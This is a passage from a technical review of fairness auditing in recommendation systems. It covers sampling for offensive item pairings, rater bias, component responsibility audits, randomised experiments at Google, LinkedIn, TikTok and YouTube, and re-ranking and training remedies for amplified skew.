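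A test on so few people can easily miss a real bias. In this example, a gap below about 10 percentage points can't be distinguished from chance, so such a result doesn't show that the model is fair. In a large company's test, with 10 million people in each group and a success rate near 50%, even a gap of 0.05 percentage points is statistically significant. As Vasudevan says, people still have to decide whether a difference is large enough to act on.

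### Searching for offensive pairings

Averages for each group can't reveal an insulting pair of items, so someone has to look for one. Random sampling is a poor way to do this. If a pairing occurs once in every 100,000 recommendations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a random sample of *n* is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^n$$

If a pairing appears once in every 100,000 recommendations, a random sample of 10,000 has a 9.5% chance of including it at least once. A sample of 100,000 raises the chance to 63%, and reaching 95% takes about 300,000. At ten seconds per recommendation, one person would need more than 800 hours to review that many, or about five months of full-time work. A service that makes 100 million recommendations a day would show the pairing about 1,000 times a day.

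Finding one offensive pairing is much easier than finding them all. If a model produces 100 different such pairings, each once in 100,000 recommendations, a sample of 3,000 recommendations has a 95% chance of including at least one. A sample would need about 760,000 recommendations to have the same chance of including all 100.

A targeted search starts from items likely to be part of an insulting pairing, such as films about slavery, the Holocaust, religious minorities or gay life. Engineers list each item's nearest neighbours, the items whose embeddings match it best, and reviewers read the results. With 500 sensitive items and 20 neighbours each, reviewers have 10,000 pairs to check, which takes about 28 hours at the same pace. The search covers a rarely watched documentary as thoroughly as a hit, whereas a random sample of recommendations would rarely include the documentary. Walmart's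 site paired a Martin Luther King film with *Planet of the Apes* through hand-made groups, so a search of embeddings alone would have missed it. Reviewers should therefore also check the final "similar items" list that the site displays.

Testers can expose problems that ordinary inputs don't by giving the model hostile ones, which for a recommendation model are often invented viewing histories. They might combine several films popular with racists and a documentary about civil rights, then see what the model recommends next. They could also add a few hundred fake viewings that link two items, retrain a copy of the model, and check whether it starts recommending the two together. This would show how easily a small group of users could deliberately create an insulting association.

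Neither LinkedIn's account nor Meta's describes using neighbour searches or hostile inputs to test recommendations, so both checks remain suggestions here. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest documented practice, based on interviews with 11 engineers and researchers working on recommendation models at seven large technology companies. Before launch, the interviewees searched by hand for unexpected results over several rounds, relying mainly on experience and intuition. Related work on text supports starting from a list of sensitive terms. Bakalar and colleagues recount that researchers at Jigsaw found that their filter for abusive comments flagged harmless ones containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The researchers improved the filter by adding neutral examples of those words to the training data.

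A targeted search finds only the problems its designers thought to look for. A small random sample can help catch problems they didn't anticipate, and user reports can suggest more to search for.

### Who should judge the samples

A reviewer who doesn't know the slander that gay men are a danger to children might see nothing wrong with listing a sex-offender search beside a gay dating app. People from the affected culture are more likely to recognise such an insult. Bakalar and colleagues recommend seeking input from people with lived experience of a potential harm, but they don't describe a panel that judged recommendations. Holstein and colleagues' interviewees also worried about blind spots among the crowdworkers who help build and test models.

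How a company combines the ratings matters as much as whom it recruits. If 18 of 20 raters see nothing wrong with a pairing and the two who object are the only ones from the group it insults, a majority vote discards the most informative answers. Reporting each group's ratings separately avoids this. Recruiting several people from the group also helps, since they may disagree with one another.

To check whether human raters treat groups differently, the Meta team compares their decisions on posts with those of an expert in the company's written policy. The team uses signal detection theory rather than simple error rates, which would mislead because they depend on how many easy cases each group's posts include. In this model from psychology, a rater weighs the evidence and flags a post when the evidence passes a threshold. The model estimates that threshold from the raters' mistakes.

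The same method could be used on pairings. Suppose 10% of the sampled pairings involving each of two religions are truly insulting. Raters wrongly flag 5% of harmless pairings and miss 20% of insulting ones for the first religion, but wrongly flag 2% and miss 40% for the second. The estimated threshold for flagging a pairing is then a 23% chance that it is insulting for the first religion and a 47% chance for the second. The raters therefore give the second religion less protection, perhaps without realising it. The estimate assumes that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, which may not hold if most pairings are either obvious or truly ambiguous.

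This method can't correct a mistake that the expert shares. If neither the policy nor the expert recognises an insult, raters who flag it will appear wrong. People from the affected culture therefore need a say in the policy and the expert judgements, as well as the everyday ratings.

### Tracing a bad result through several stages

Once reviewers find an offensive pairing, engineers have to work out which part of the system produced it. They can switch off one component at a time and see whether the pairing disappears, but *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) shows how much this test can miss.

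Suppose two retrieval routes both find the horror film that the service recommends beside the documentary. The film disappears only if both routes are switched off, so a test that switches off one component at a time would find neither responsible. Li and colleagues call a component responsible if switching it off changes the result, either alone or after other changes that leave the result as it was. Its degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + κ), where κ is the smallest number of other changes needed. Each route scores 1/2, because switching it off removes the film only after one other change, switching off the other route.

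A retrieval route can affect whether an item is recommended without ever retrieving it. In one test on MovieLens, *Mary Poppins* missed a user's top ten. One of the nine routes hadn't found the film but had given points to competing films. With three other routes already off, switching off this one let *Mary Poppins* reach the ranking stage, which placed it sixth.

The researchers built systems with nine retrieval routes and one ranking model, using data on films, beauty products and online shopping. They tried three ways of combining the routes and examined 258,809 pairs of a user and an item the user later chose. After each change they reran every later stage, because removing one route alters what the others contribute and which items the ranking model compares. When they switched off one control at a time, they found only 0.36% to 7.45% of the responsible controls. For items that did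 appear in the top ten, the relevant case for an offensive recommendation, they found 0.39% to 18.84%.

Testing every combination of controls finds all the controls responsible for the items that appeared, but this takes 512 runs per user with nine controls and more than a billion with 30. Testing 128 random combinations for each control found 74% to 94% of the responsible controls.

The low figures partly reflect a broad definition of responsibility. If all nine routes find the same film and any one of them is enough to keep it in the list, all nine count as responsible, but the one-at-a-time test identifies none of them. An engineer can block the film at the end of the process without knowing which routes are responsible. The audit is more useful for preventing a recurrence, and it shows that a component can be responsible even if switching it off changes nothing. Li and colleagues rebuilt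 their systems from public data and didn't test offensive items or treat the ranking model as a possible cause, so the percentages may be quite different inside a real company.

### Deciding whether to release

LinkedIn's handling of "People Also Viewed" is the clearest published example of a release decision. The original gender gap was 13.3% by the company's measure. Engineers first tried to close it without using gender, for example by adding other information about members, but the gap never fell below 10.7%. They then adjusted the scores separately for men and women, which reduced the gap to zero in tests on stored data. This result is less impressive than it looks because the adjustment makes scores match outcomes in each group, which is what the measure checks.

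LinkedIn's rules allow a correction based on gender only as a last resort, and only if its benefits clearly outweigh its risks. Raising women's scores would show their profiles to more people and might bring them more harassment, so the company checked for this in an A/B test before deciding on a full release.

Neither LinkedIn's account nor Meta's states how large a gap would stop a launch. Without a limit set in advance, a team under pressure can decide that whatever gap it finds is acceptable. Most of the people Yan and colleagues interviewed could choose whether to act on their fairness team's advice. One said that removing a single feature was simple, but that anything requiring a lot of work would need a broader discussion.

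Some problems can't appear before launch, because stored data don't show how people will respond to new recommendations. A feedback loop, for instance, starts only once people use the model. The people Yan and colleagues interviewed often found biases after launch that their earlier checks had missed.

### What gets in the way

Everyone Yan and colleagues interviewed spent 10% or less of their time on fairness. Their managers gave more weight to other results, and they didn't treat unfairness as an emergency the way they would a system failure. Several were fairly neutral about spending more time on fairness.

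Teams lose much of the time available for these checks to unclear metrics. Researchers have proposed dozens of measures but given little guidance on choosing between them, according to *RecSys Fairness Metrics* (2022), which is based on interviews with practitioners. Smith and colleagues, as summarised by Yan and colleagues, found that practitioners were unsure whose interests to put first and whether to measure the whole ranking or only the top few places. Yan and colleagues' interviewees wrote more than five new measures in a typical project, and half had trouble reusing older ones because nobody had recorded what they were for.

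The interviews, held in 2022, involved only 11 people, who can't represent a whole industry. Those who agreed to talk may also care more about fairness than their colleagues do. Holstein and colleagues also had trouble recruiting because many people they contacted refused, fearing bad publicity or revealing trade secrets.

The timing of the checks would be easier to change than the pressure on staff. Interviewees praised their legal teams, which joined at the start of a project and gave clear reasons when they said no. Fairness teams usually joined only after the model was running on real users, and sometimes commented on a design the engineers had already replaced.

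## Randomised experiments on live traffic

Stored data can't show how users would have responded to films they never saw. A company can find out by choosing some users or requests at random, changing what appears on the screen, and recording what people do. Google published a founding study of this kind on ranking fairness in 2019, and LinkedIn followed in 2020 and 2022 with studies of A/B tests. Researchers at TikTok, YouTube and elsewhere have since developed similar methods, often for purposes other than fairness.

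### What a click log leaves out

Users can click only on what the old model showed them. Suppose the film service recommends 100 action films and 100 romances, and users enjoy all 200. The log would be the same whether the model had found every film in the catalogue that they would enjoy, or every action film they would enjoy but only half the romances.

Dong, Jin and colleagues (2024) use a similar example from their work at TikTok in *Measuring Fairness in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems with Missing Labels*. They prove that logged recommendations alone can't show whether a system is equally likely to recommend the items people would like from each group. Treating every missing click as a dislike gives the wrong answer in the second case, because it counts the 100 missed romances as films that nobody wanted. Predicting the missing clicks with another model doesn't help either, because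 the company would have to check those predictions on films that users never saw.

### Google's random pairs

Beutel and colleagues collected the missing information for a small percentage of requests. For each of these requests, Google picked two candidates at random from the retrieval stage and showed them in second and third place, in random order. If the user clicked one of the two, Google recorded the request, the pair, the clicked item and how much the user engaged with it afterwards. Most of these requests gave no usable comparison because the user clicked neither item.

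Researchers can then use each recorded click to test any ranking model. The model's pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the clicked item higher. If the candidate lists are equally long and this accuracy is the same for clicked items from two groups, those items also have the same average rank.

Overall accuracy can hide a serious fault, as in this example adapted from the paper. A model ranks three action films and three romances for each of two users. The first user clicks an action film in fourth place, below two action films and a romance. The second clicks a romance in fourth place, below all three action films. Each clicked film ranks above two of the other five, so accuracy is 40% in both cases. But the action film ranks above two of the three romances, while the romance ranks above none of the action films. Beutel and colleagues therefore also calculated accuracy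 separately for pairs from the same group and pairs from different groups.

### A subgroup ranked too low

The researchers tested a large Google recommendation system on a sensitive subgroup that made up about 0.2% of all items, but named neither the system nor the subgroup. They reported that the model was more accurate for other items than for those in the subgroup, by 8.3% over all pairs, 14.9% within groups and 35.6% between groups.

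The overall gap is smaller than both of its parts, probably because the subgroup is so small that almost every candidate's rivals come from outside it. Overall accuracy therefore depends mostly on mixed pairs for subgroup items and on same-group pairs for other items. The invented accuracies in this table come close to all three of Google's results.

| | Same-group pairs | Mixed pairs | All pairs |
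|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for other items (invented) | 65% | 81% | 65% |
| Accuracy for subgroup items (invented) | 57% | 60% | 60% |
| Advantage of other items in this example | 14% | 35% | 8% |
| Advantage that Google measured | 14.9% | 35.6% | 8.3% |

A company that checked only the figure for all pairs would have missed most of the problem. Across all pairs, the model ranked subgroup items too low when later engagement was low and slightly too high when it was high. In mixed pairs, it ranked them too low at every level of later engagement.

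The gap within groups was less worrying. Items in a small subgroup tend to be similar, so it is harder to predict which of two a user will click. When the researchers removed pairs of very similar items, they found no meaningful difference.

Google kept the accuracies themselves confidential, so outsiders can't tell how badly the model served the subgroup. A 35.6% advantage could mean 80% accuracy against 59%, or 60% against 44%, which would be less accurate than predicting clicks on subgroup items by tossing a coin.

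### A penalty for uneven accuracy

To close the gap between groups, Beutel and colleagues added a regulariser to the model's training. For each mixed pair, let *m* be the clicked item's score minus the other item's score. Let *b* be 1 if the user clicked the subgroup item and −1 if the user clicked the other one. Training then minimises:

$$\text{prediction error} + \left|\operatorname{Corr}(m, b)\right|$$

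The correlation is zero if the model separates clicked from unclicked items by the same average margin for both groups. Suppose the margins are 0.3 and 0.1 in two pairs where users clicked the other item, and −0.1 and −0.3 in two pairs where they clicked the subgroup item. The correlation is −0.89, so the penalty is 0.89. If the margins were 0.3 and −0.1 for each group, the penalty would be zero. The researchers balanced the training pairs so that about half of the clicks were on subgroup items, because such clicks would otherwise have been too rare to calculate the correlation reliably.

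Google used a random half of the recorded pairs for the penalty and the other half to score the new model. On the scoring pairs, the advantage of other items in mixed pairs fell from 35.6% to 2.6%, and the overall advantage fell from 8.3% to 2.5%. The gap within groups, which the penalty didn't target, was 16.7%. Since users had already made their choices, Google could score a new model on these pairs without showing its rankings to anyone.

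The penalty needs group labels only during training. This mattered because Google knew the group of only a small percentage of items, so it couldn't move subgroup items up the list on the live service. However, the penalty compares average margins, and equal averages don't guarantee that the model gets the same share of pairs right for each group. Beutel and colleagues adopted it because it worked in practice.

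Part of the improvement came from a drop in accuracy for other items in mixed pairs, to about their accuracy in same-group pairs. Most of Google's live experiments with such models found no overall change in engagement. That is good for the company, but it is weak evidence about the effect on users interested in the subgroup, because changes to 0.2% of items would barely affect the total.

### How the model passed one test and failed another

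Beutel and colleagues also compared how often users clicked the subgroup item in a mixed pair with how often the model ranked it first. In the original model, the two rates were about the same. By this measure, the model gave subgroup items as much exposure as users' clicks justified, yet it was much less accurate for those items.

Both results can be true because exposure counts only how often the model puts subgroup items first, regardless of whether users click the subgroup item in those pairs. Suppose users click one item in each of 100 mixed pairs and choose the subgroup item 40 times.

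| | Original model | Model with equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right when users clicked the subgroup item (40 pairs) | 20 (50%) | 24 (60%) |
| Right when users clicked the other item (60 pairs) | 40 (67%) | 36 (60%) |
| Times it ranked the subgroup item first | 40 | 48 |

The original model ranks the subgroup item first 40 times, exactly as often as users click it, but 20 of those rankings are wrong. It gives other items a 33% advantage, close to the gap Google found. The second model is equally accurate for both groups but ranks subgroup items first more often than users click them. Google's penalty had the same effect.

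The two tests conflict only because the models make mistakes. A model that got all 100 pairs right would pass both. (The calibration proof described earlier uses a more extreme version of the same conflict.) Until models are that accurate, a company has to choose between the tests. Beutel and colleagues chose to show subgroup items more often, so that people who want them are more likely to find them. This is reasonable when an unwanted suggestion does the user little harm, but some other items lose places that their clicks would justify.

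The original model could still have amplified the skew in users' choices despite the exposure result, because the pairs come from anywhere in the candidate list, including positions that users rarely see. A model could match the click rate over all such pairs and still fill the top ten with items from one group.

### From random pairs to random traffic

Random pairs also can't correct for unfairness in retrieval, as Beutel and colleagues acknowledge. Bower, Lum and colleagues (2022) illustrate the problem in *Random Isn't Always Fair* with an example of ten users and ten creators, based on their experience at Twitter. Retrieval gives each user four candidates, and one creator is on every user's list. If each user looks only at the first item, the ranking model gives every creator one view. Putting the candidates in random order gives the creator on every list 2.5 views on average, while six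 of the others drop to 0.75. This can happen in practice when a service fills short candidate lists with popular items.

TikTok's design avoids some of this by choosing videos at random from the whole candidate pool, typically for fewer than one request in 1,000. Dong and colleagues then estimate how well the system finds the videos that people like from each group of creators. For group *k*, the estimate is:

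$$\hat{U}_k = \frac{\text{share of normal recommendations that are by } k \text{ and liked}}{\text{share of random recommendations that are by } k \text{ and liked}}$$

Suppose liked videos by young creators make up 12% of normal recommendations and 4% of random ones, a ratio of 3. For older creators the shares are 24% and 10%, a ratio of 2.4. The system is therefore 0.8 times as good at finding liked videos by older creators as by young ones, although it recommends more of them. The researchers measure the gap by dividing the standard deviation of the ratios by their average, which gives 0.3 / 2.7, or 11.1%. They use this figure as their limit because it corresponds to the four-fifths rule used in hiring.

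They applied the method to TikTok recommendations in Japan over two weeks in April and May 2024, and published the data. Creators aged 18 to 24 had an advantage over others, but the gap was significantly below 11.1% on every day except one. They counted a video as liked if the user did any of six things, including watching it to the end. This definition is broad, since people may finish a short video out of idleness.

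Dong and colleagues also developed a quick way to test whether the gap differs between the two versions in an A/B test. To try it out, they resampled the logs as if TikTok had promoted older creators. Giving older creators 1.25 times the weight reduced the gap, but doubling it reversed the advantage and made the gap larger. These were simulations, so they don't show how viewers or creators would have reacted.

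According to *ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), YouTube still collects random pairs but uses them to keep other measures from falling when engineers change the ranking model. For each pair, the system finds the item that a new model would rank higher and checks, for example, whether the user liked it. The average over many pairs predicts how the new model would affect likes. Across 100 past A/B tests, the predictions for one measure had a correlation of 0.82 with the actual changes. This supports Google's idea that engineers can use old pairs to score new models, although predictions can correlate well with changes and still get their size wrong. A company could protect a group's exposure in the same way, but Chang and colleagues don't report doing so.

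Other researchers have tried to use pairs as a remedy as well as a measurement. Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025), in *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, simulated a new platform that shows each user two creators in a set order, with every possible ordered pair shown to the same number of users. They counted an outcome as fair to the third-best creator, for example, if that creator ended up third or higher by number of followers. Each creator got a fair outcome in at least 80% of simulations with the pairs, while the worst-off creator got one in 57% or 58% of simulations without them.

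The simulation assumes that all users agree on which creators are best, so it can't represent groups with different tastes. The design would also need 999,000 ordered pairs for only 1,000 creators. In a test on MovieLens, the design helped less when the platform started with a strong bias.

### Inequality as the result of an A/B test

Google's method requires knowing which group an item belongs to, but LinkedIn developed one that doesn't need group labels. In an ordinary A/B test, the company compares an average, such as visits per member, between two versions. In *Fairness Through Experimentation*, Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020) point out that a new feature can leave this average unchanged while some members visit more and others stop visiting.

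They measure this with the Atkinson index, which economists use for incomes. For *n* members with $x_1, \dots, x_n$ visits each, the index is:

$$A_\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} x_i^{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} x_i}$$

The parameter ε sets how strongly the index reacts to inequality. Suppose ε is 0.5 and two members average two visits. If each visits twice, the average square root of their visit counts is √2, its square is 2, and the index is 1 − 2/2 = 0. If one visits four times and the other never visits, the average square root is 1, its square is 1, and the index is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

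Choosing ε is a value judgement, so Saint-Jacques and colleagues ask decision-makers to imagine a company that expects a million visits a week, 95% of them from half of its members. They then ask how many visits the decision-makers would give up to reduce that share to 70%. Someone who would give up about 250,000 has an ε of 0.5. The researchers treat a rise of 0.01 in the index as equivalent to losing 1% of visits, but by their formula this is accurate only when the index starts close to zero. If it starts at 0.5, the same rise is equivalent to losing 2% of visits.

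To check whether a difference between the new version and the old one could be due to chance, they divide it by its standard error:

$$T = \frac{A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{old}}}{\sqrt{\hat{V}}}$$

Here $\hat{V}$ is the estimated variance of the difference. The preprint omits the square root. If the index rises by 0.002 and the variance is 0.000001, the correct result is 2, just enough for significance at the 5% level, but the preprint's formula gives 2,000.

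A test can also reduce inequality among its participants while increasing it across the site. If LinkedIn offers a feature only to moderately and very active members, and only the moderately active ones respond, those two groups become more alike. But the moderately active members also move further ahead of the members who rarely visit and never received the feature. Saint-Jacques and colleagues therefore also estimate the index for the whole membership.

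### Job alerts and thousands of other tests

LinkedIn's main example is Instant Job Notifications, which alerts suitable job seekers within minutes of a vacancy appearing. The feature increased applications, spread them more evenly across vacancies and reduced inequality in engagement. Members with weaker professional networks gained more (a reported 6.72%) than well-connected ones (2.66%). LinkedIn multiplied its figures by a random number for confidentiality, so they are a reliable guide only to the direction of these effects, not their size.

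Saint-Jacques and colleagues suggest that poorly connected members had been less likely to hear about vacancies from contacts. They also suggest that some people, women in particular, hold back when they see that many others have applied. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested the alert as a whole, so it can't separate their effects.

LinkedIn applied the method to thousands of experiments over more than a year, and each month its staff discussed the most extreme results with the teams responsible. Many teams hadn't intended the effects on inequality. One promotion of a feature looked harmless on average but increased inequality, and the company eventually cancelled it. Faster pages and an app for slow connections often reduced inequality, probably because the least active members had slower devices. Sending new members one or two notifications in their first week also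 reduced it.

Bundling notifications for the most active members reduced inequality too, but mainly by affecting people at the top. A lower index therefore doesn't prove that anyone at the bottom is better off. Because the company picked the most extreme results from thousands, chance probably exaggerated some of them.

When LinkedIn announced the programme, Fortune (2020) reported that the company was testing every change to make sure none disadvantaged minority groups. The index alone can't show this, because it doesn't depend on which users are at the top. If two women visit four times each and two men never visit, the index is the same as if the men and women swapped places. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (2024) studies two other measures on Twitter that need no demographic labels, one of which is the share of engagement that goes to the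 top 1% of users. As the title suggests, reducing overall inequality can narrow gaps between groups, but a company needs group labels to confirm that it has.

### Measuring which group gains

LinkedIn added a measure that does use group labels in *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques, 2022). It takes the average of some activity, such as job views, for each group and compares the groups' shares of the total of these averages. For *k* groups with shares $s_1, \dots, s_k$, the statistic is:

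$$D = \frac{k}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(s_i - \frac{1}{k}\right)^2$$

LinkedIn compares an inequality statistic between the two versions in an A/B test. The statistic is 0 if all groups have the same average and 1 if only one group is active. For two groups with shares of 40% and 60%, each share differs from an equal split by 0.1, so the statistic is 2 × (0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.04. At 45% and 55%, it is 0.01.

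*D* can fall even when the disadvantaged group gains less than the other group. Suppose women's average rises from 4 job views to 18 and men's from 6 to 22. The shares move from 40/60 to 45/55 and *D* falls, but men gained 16 views to the women's 14, and the gap grew from 2 to 4. Friedberg and colleagues regard this property as an advantage because they want to detect movement towards parity. They also note that parity isn't the same as fairness, because groups may want different things.

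LinkedIn ran hundreds of A/B tests a day, each with many measures, so chance would produce many false alarms. The company therefore uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons, a result would need a p-value below 0.000005. In simulations of 1,000 A/B tests, the corrected method raised no false alarms and detected 74% of the real differences between groups.

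The published case study covers a 2021 campaign of more than 100 experiments to get members to visit LinkedIn more often. To measure the combined effect of the changes, the company withheld all of them from 2% of members. In October and early November, the campaign increased job and page views but widened the gap between men and women. LinkedIn then used an algorithm to search 15 member characteristics for groups that had responded differently. Among previously inactive members, men were visiting more and women less, while active men and women responded similarly.

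By January 2022, when all the changes were in place, the effect on parity had faded, though the estimates were still slightly negative. Friedberg and colleagues think that later changes probably helped. The first result may also have been partly luck, since the system flags only extreme results and these tend to shrink when measured again. The comparison also can't show which of the 100 or more experiments caused the difference.

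### Small groups and missing labels

A rare group produces few useful observations even on a very large service. If 0.2% of candidates belong to Google's subgroup, only about 4,000 of every million random pairs will contain one subgroup item and one other item. If users click on an item in 5% of those pairs, and choose the subgroup item 40% of the time, Google gets 80 clicks on subgroup items. With so few clicks, it can estimate the model's accuracy for subgroup items only to within about 11 percentage points.

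A/B tests also have difficulty detecting small changes in small groups of users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in click rate from 5% to 5.25%, a company needs about 122,000 users in each version. To detect the same rise in a group that makes up 1% of users, it needs about 12 million in each version.

Companies that have too few customers in some countries sometimes pool the data from all their customers and train one model to estimate a treatment's effect on each individual. The model's estimates can then be systematically wrong for a whole country. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) examines such a model at the travel site Booking.com.

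Many groups are also missing from the analysis. LinkedIn's representation alerts compare only men and women, because the company lacked data on other gender identities. TikTok's published data include creators' age but not their race, gender or religion. *AB Testing For Inclusive and Equitable Engineering* (2021) describes problems of inclusiveness in A/B tests of the screens people see when they first set up Windows. A company that has labels may still not publish which group it studied, so outsiders can't judge whether a 35.6% gap affects people with an obscure hobby or a religious minority.

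### When the two versions affect each other

The standard analysis of an A/B test assumes that the version one user gets doesn't affect other users, but on a recommendation service it often does. Suppose the film service gives half of its users a new model, which recommends more romances to men than the old one does. The men's clicks enter the shared training data, so the old model learns from them and also starts recommending more romances to men. The difference between the versions shrinks, and the company underestimates the new model's effect.

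*Reducing Symbiosis Bias through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* calls this problem symbiosis bias and confirms it with data from a large test on a global service. One solution is to train each model only on clicks from its own users, but this leaves both models with less data, especially a new model tested on 1% of users. If the models share data in such a test, the other 99% of users still produce clicks on the old model's recommendations, so the new model's feedback loop can hardly develop. A successful short trial is therefore weak evidence that a skew won't grow after a full launch.

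Effects on creators are even harder to measure. If a new model shows women's videos more often to half of the viewers, the other half still sees videos by the same women, so comparing the two groups of viewers can't show whether those women earned more followers or made more videos. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes a design that splits creators as well, so that viewers of the new version see only videos by creators assigned to it. This separates the effects, but if each version gets 10% of the creators, its viewers lose access to the other 90%, including perhaps most of those who make videos for a small minority. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) examines the drawbacks of such designs.

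### Exposing people to harm in order to measure it

Live tests can also harm the people in them. Platforms generally don't ask users before enrolling them in a particular experiment, and many users never learn that they took part. Randomising even one request in 1,000 would fill a million requests with random items on a service that handles a billion.

The best defence of such tests is that launching an untested model may be worse, because it exposes everyone to any faults the model has. LinkedIn's test of higher scores for women in "People Also Viewed" put some women at risk of more harassment, but an untested launch would have put every woman on the site at risk.

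This argument applies only when the harm is uncertain. Reviewers can judge before launch that showing *Planet of the Apes* beside a film about Martin Luther King is insulting, without testing the pairing on thousands of people, and click rates wouldn't measure the insult. A company that randomises its recommendations should therefore remove known offensive pairings first, even though the remaining items are no longer a perfectly random sample.

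The design of the experiment also affects how much it disrupts the service for users. Google changed only two places in a list and drew both items from candidates that the retrieval stage had already selected as relevant. Chang and colleagues note that randomising whole lists can make the service significantly worse for users. Reusing old pairs to score new models reduces the number of people involved, but tastes and catalogues change, so the company eventually has to collect new pairs.

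Withholding something useful can also harm people. The 2% of LinkedIn members in the 2021 comparison group went without the company's changes for months, which matters more if one of those changes would have helped them find a job. By contrast, showing a random sample of women an advert for lumber jobs would only briefly distract most of them.

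## Trials of methods that reduce amplification

A company that finds its model exaggerates a skew can reorder the finished recommendation lists, train the model differently, or block particular results. Each remedy is based on an assumption about the cause, so trying it also tests that assumption. The test is often weak, because a remedy can work even if the assumption is wrong.

### Swapping the films that cost least

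Re-ranking changes a model's recommendation lists without changing the model. Tsintzou and colleagues replace films from the over-recommended category in a group's lists with films from the other category until the group's preference ratio matches its value in the data. At each step, they choose the swap that reduces the predicted score least.

Suppose a user's history is 60% action, but the model recommends five action films. Two swaps are enough to restore the 60%.

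| Film | Predicted score | Original list | List after two swaps | Chance that the user accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| Action 2 | 0.80 | Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Action 3 | 0.70 | Yes | Yes | 78% |
| Action 4 | 0.60 | Yes | No | |
| Action 5 | 0.50 | Yes | No | |
| Romance 1 | 0.45 | No | Yes | 50% |
| Romance 2 | 0.40 | No | Yes | 44% |

Replacing Action 5 with Romance 1 lowers the total score by 0.05, and replacing Action 4 with Romance 2 lowers it by 0.20. Together, the two replacements lower it by 7%, from 3.50 to 3.25.

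The full method searches the whole group for the swaps that lower the total score least. With two categories, no other set of lists that matches the group's past mix has a higher total score. But these swaps may all involve the same people. If half of the men like romance almost as much as action, they could receive all the romances while the other men keep all-action lists, and the group's bias disparity would still be zero.

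Tsintzou and colleagues also ran the method through five simulated rounds of recommending and retraining. Preferences that started at 65% or below stayed roughly constant. Stronger preferences still grew, though much less than without the swaps. They grew because a film's chance of acceptance depends on its score, as in the earlier simulation. The user in the table accepts 2.67 action films and 0.94 romances on average (last column). Action films therefore make up 60% of the list but 74% of the accepted films, which become the training data for the next round.

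That result depends on the original scores accurately predicting what people want. If the model underrates romances, which is one reason to re-rank, real users would accept more of them than the simulated users did, and less of the skew would return.

### Calibrated lists

In *Calibrated Recommendations*, Steck (2018) applied the same idea to each person separately. A calibrated list has the same mix of genres as the user's history. Steck argued that models trained for accuracy crowd out people's lesser interests. In a public set of 20 million film ratings, the most popular film in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be watched as the tenth most popular. Someone whose viewing is 70% romance and 30% action is 2.33 times (0.7/0.3) as likely to watch a romance as an action film. Because 2.33 is greater than 2.1, even the tenth most popular romance is a better prediction than the most popular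 action film, so the most accurate list of ten contains no action films.

Steck's method chooses the list *L* that maximises:

$$(1-\lambda)\, S(L) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q_L)$$

*S* is the total predicted score, *p* is the user's past mix of genres and *q* is the mix in the list. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two mixes. It is sensitive to changes in small genres, so cutting a genre from 2% to 1% counts for more than cutting one from 50% to 49%. The weight λ sets how much calibration matters. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten films from 100 candidates, so the method builds the list one film at a time, adding whichever film improves the total most.

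Steck tested this on about 140,000 users. Recall is the share of a user's hidden films that appear in the list.

| Weight on calibration (λ) | Recall, top 10 | Divergence, top 10 | Recall, top 50 | Divergence, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 | 0.464 | 0.185 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 | 0.464 | 0.141 |
| 0.95 | 0.121 | 0.065 | 0.453 | 0.037 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.417 | 0.009 |

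In a list of 50, the method removed 80% of the divergence and reduced recall by only 2%. In a list of ten, a moderate weight removed 60% of the divergence and reduced recall by 5%, but the heaviest weight shown reduced recall by more than half. The benefit was clearest for the 10% of users with the worst-matched lists. Documentaries made up about 3% of these users' viewing but were almost absent from their original top 50.

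The drop in recall is expected under Steck's argument, although tests on stored data favour past viewing patterns and so overstate the loss of accuracy. The drop in divergence does not show what caused the skew, because re-ranking imposes a mix whether the skew came from limited places in the list, popularity or a programming error.

Re-ranking can't add items that earlier stages have removed. In *Calibrated Recommendations*, a survey of 53 papers, Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) found that researchers most often re-rank the model's top 100 items. If those 100 include no documentaries, the re-ranked list won't include any.

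### A penalty on the popularity layer

Lin and colleagues changed the training instead. To weaken the layer that they blame for popularity bias, they add a penalty on its strength:

$$\text{prediction error} + \beta\,\sigma_1^2$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is the leading singular value and β sets the size of the penalty. In the earlier example, where training stopped early, the model scored a hit 0.12 and an obscure film 0.08, although full training would have ranked the obscure film first. Halving the leading layer changes the scores to about 0.04 and 0.06, which corrects the order.

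Calculating the singular value exactly at every step would be impractical. On MovieLens it took 649 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 0.18 seconds for ordinary training. Lin and colleagues avoid this by estimating the leading layer's item weights from the sum of each item's predicted scores, which serves as a proxy for the item's popularity. The estimate came within 0.5% of the true value on the three datasets they checked and added almost no time.

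The penalty was tested on seven datasets, with accuracy measured by nDCG. Five of the datasets were each evaluated with an ordinary random test set and a second test set in which every item was about equally common. The other two, Yahoo and Coat, include responses to items shown at random.

| Dataset | Ordinary test | Equally common items | Randomly shown items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.357 → 0.386 | 0.149 → 0.175 | |
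| Douban | 0.044 → 0.046 | 0.012 → 0.019 | |
| Yelp | 0.042 → 0.045 | 0.016 → 0.025 | |
| Gowalla | 0.118 → 0.134 | 0.044 → 0.070 | |
| Globo | 0.171 → 0.168 | 0.003 → 0.026 | |
| Yahoo | | | 0.667 → 0.679 |
| Coat | | | 0.555 → 0.587 |

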